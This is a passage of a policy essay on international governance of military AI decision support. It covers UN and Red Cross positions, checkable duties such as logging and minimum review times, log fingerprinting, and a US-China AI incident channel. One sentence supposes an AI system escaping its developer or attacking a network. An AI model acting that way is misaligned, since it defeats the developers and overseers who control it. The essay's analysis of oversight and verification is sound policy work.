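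Participants proposed responses ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. They did not agree on any of these, and Russia firmly opposed binding measures. Even the strictest proposal was about targeting, so it might not have covered an AI forecast. Most participants wanted to continue the discussions.

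The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) says it had to send the First Committee a factual summary of the discussion. On 30 October 2026 the committee approved a third resolution, with 171 states in favour. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). The phrase suggests something more regular than a single meeting, and governments could use the dialogue to discuss decision support in detail. Attendance is voluntary, though, and the United States has already skipped one round.

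The UN's other new bodies on AI will not cover military decision support. Bruun and colleagues point out that a 40-member scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance both have mandates limited to civilian uses. In November, the Assembly's Second Committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian resolution on AI that also explicitly excludes military use. The separation makes diplomatic sense because it lets states cooperate on health or education without arguing about targets, but it suits the technology badly because civilians and armed forces can use the same models. US forces used Claude, a commercial model, inside Maven. The scientific panel could study how often such a model invents facts when a hospital uses it, but not when a military headquarters does.

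### The Red Cross and the missing treaty

The ICRC has set out recommendations in a series of papers since 2019. It wants AI to support the people who decide on the use of force, not to replace their judgment. It recommends that armed forces limit the tasks they give to such systems, test them in the conditions where they will use them, and train users to recognise errors and bias. It also says they should be prepared to decide at human speed, even when the software could go much faster. The ICRC regards some of these measures as required by existing law and the rest as advice.

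The ICRC's public appeals are simpler and fit decision support less well. In November 2026, when governments gave the Geneva group until 2028 to write its instrument, the ICRC repeated that "life-and-death decisions" must never go to machines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). An officer who approves Maven's list in a few seconds would comply with that rule. Oh's *S. Korea, U.N. discuss N. Korean nuclear issue, military AI* reports a broader formula from Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, who told a conference in Seoul that humans must keep control of, and responsibility for, decisions involving AI.

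No government appears to have proposed a draft treaty or protocol on military decision support. The ban that participants discussed in June had no draft text. By comparison, 14 delegations submitted a draft protocol on autonomous weapons in 2023, though there is still no treaty on that subject either.

### Is existing law enough?

In the talks on autonomous weapons, some states oppose new rules, arguing that existing law suffices and that experts should only clarify how it applies. This argument is easier to make for decision support, because a person always makes the decision and the law already binds that person. An officer who bombs a school because of an old map has the same duty to check the target as one who relies on Maven. The UN mission that investigated the Minab strike based its finding on the ordinary duty of precautions, without relying on any rule about software. New rules would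 also become outdated quickly. A treaty drafted in 2021 would probably not have covered language models.

For target lists, this is mostly right about the duty to verify a target, which already exists, but wrong about the evidence, because the law doesn't specify what attackers must record about their software. Without a record, investigators have to depend on anonymous officials, as they largely have over Minab.

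States also disagree about what existing law requires. According to Bruun and colleagues, Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC hold that humanitarian law implicitly requires human control and judgment over autonomous weapons, while the United States considers such control and judgment useful guidance but not a legal requirement. Guterres listed uncertainty about how the law applies among his main concerns.

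The argument that existing law already covers decision support is weakest for forecasts. A government that puts its missiles on alert because of a forecast has not attacked anyone, so the duty of precautions does not yet apply. The UN Charter sets no standard of evidence either, so a new rule on forecasts would not duplicate an existing one.

### Six duties that someone could check

Governments could turn the general promises into concrete duties. Some would be new, and others would make existing duties easier to check.

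| Duty | What a state would promise | How someone could check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Lawyers review software before staff use it in decisions on force, and again after major updates | Inspectors compare the dates of reviews with software versions | A careless review completed on time |
| Logging | Staff keep each alert with its sources, model version, objections and the final decision | Inspectors compare the log with other records | Doubts that people raised only in conversation |
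| Time to deliberate | Reviewers get a minimum time unless an attack is already under way | Inspectors examine time stamps and staffing | A reviewer who opens a file and doesn't read it |
| Independent sources | A second source shares no sensor, database or model with the first | Trainers plant a false report in an exercise and see whether both sources repeat it | A shared source that nobody has noticed |
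| Limits on use | Staff do not, for example, ask software to recommend a first strike | Inspectors examine the settings and the questions that staff have asked | Use of another program |
| Crisis hotline | Officials answer calls and report certain false alarms | Both governments make test calls | Whether the person calling is telling the truth |

States that have joined the First Additional Protocol must already review new weapons, means and methods of warfare under its Article 36. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only advises is a "means or method". Governments could settle this for themselves by reviewing any software that materially affects decisions about using force.

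A minimum review time would require relatively few staff. US forces struck about 320 targets a day in Iran, and checking each for ten minutes would take about 53 hours, or seven people working eight-hour shifts. Half an hour each would take 20 people. Secrecy is the harder problem. If one state announces that its leaders will always wait 30 minutes before acting on a warning, a rival knows how long it has before they respond. A government might therefore publish the principle and give the number only to its own inspectors. The exception for an attack already under way also needs care, because a false warning could trigger it. The government could require confirmation from a second kind of sensor first, as the United States does for missile warnings.

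The limit on use is the easiest duty to evade, because an officer barred from asking for a recommendation can ask the software to compare six options and list the strongest first.

### Inspecting software that nobody may see

Missile treaties had the great advantage that inspectors could measure the weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by the pattern of neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI model will give dangerous advice. Methods for reading a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to settle disputes between experts, let alone between governments.

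Even a perfect inspection would soon be out of date, because an engineer can replace a forecasting model in an afternoon, while a missile takes months to rebuild. By inspecting A's model, B would also learn what A's satellites can see and how to fool the model.

A state's own inspectors can do much better. GAO already asks the Defense Department about its AI projects, and inspectors with the right clearances could read the logs. They would only need a random sample. If 5% of target approvals broke the minimum-time rule, a sample of 60 would include at least one violation about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954). If only 1% broke it, they would need about 300 for the same chance. They could probably examine every serious threat forecast, since there are far fewer.

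Inspectors also need to know that nobody has edited the log. Each evening, a headquarters could run the day's log through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and send the fingerprint to a court or an ally. Changing a single word in the log would produce a different fingerprint, and in practice nobody could reconstruct the log from the fingerprint. Investigators could later repeat the calculation and compare the results. The headquarters should send a fingerprint every evening, even when nothing has happened, so that the timing doesn't reveal which days were busy. This check wouldn't expose a false entry that someone made on the day itself.

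NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. Officers from several allied countries could therefore plant errors in a joint exercise and compare how many their staffs caught, without sharing national intelligence.

Adversaries will have to settle for something weaker than formal limits on military AI. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory but don't write on its behalf, think it may be too early for such limits. They suggest confidence-building measures instead, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation.

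The Vienna Document may be the most useful of these for forecasts, though it does not mention AI. It is an agreement among European, North American and several Central Asian states to notify each other at least 42 days before large military exercises and to admit observers to the biggest. If B had given such notice, A's analysts would have had an explanation for the ships leaving harbour that did not come from A's own satellites. A could also have checked by satellite whether the exercise took place where and when B had announced.

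### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with talks that it calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The next exchange was due by November.

The channel may not cover a false threat forecast, because "incident" might mean only an AI system that escapes from its developer or attacks a network. An error in a forecasting model, such as classifying an exercise as an invasion, would be less visible, and the government relying on the forecast may not yet know it is wrong.

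A 1971 agreement offers a better model. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. This binding duty began with the warning, before anyone had decided to fire. The United States and China could write a similar agreement for AI. If a system's output indicated preparations for an attack, and a government was about to raise readiness because of it, an official would have to call the other government first. Neither side would have to describe its software.

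There is good reason to doubt that the new channel would work in a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Operators on the old line between Washington and Moscow exchanged test messages every hour, which at least showed that someone was there. The new channel needs the same hourly tests, and staff on duty who are authorized to answer questions about ships.

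A's government would also have to decide how much to believe B's answer. Suppose it receives the alert that means a 19% chance of attack, calls B, and hears that the ships are on exercise. B would always say this if it weren't preparing to attack, and perhaps 95% of the time if it were, so the call lowers the chance of attack only from 19% to 18%.

A can learn much more from an offer that requires B to give something up. Suppose A asks B to turn its landing ships around for six hours, and B would agree on 60% of days when no attack was coming but only 5% of days when one was. If the ships turn, the chance of an attack drops to about 2%. If B refuses, it rises to 36%, which is still far from proof, since B may just dislike taking instructions from A. These percentages are invented, and a clever adversary could turn its ships around and return at night. But A could watch the ships turn by satellite,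 and neither government would have to reveal a secret model.
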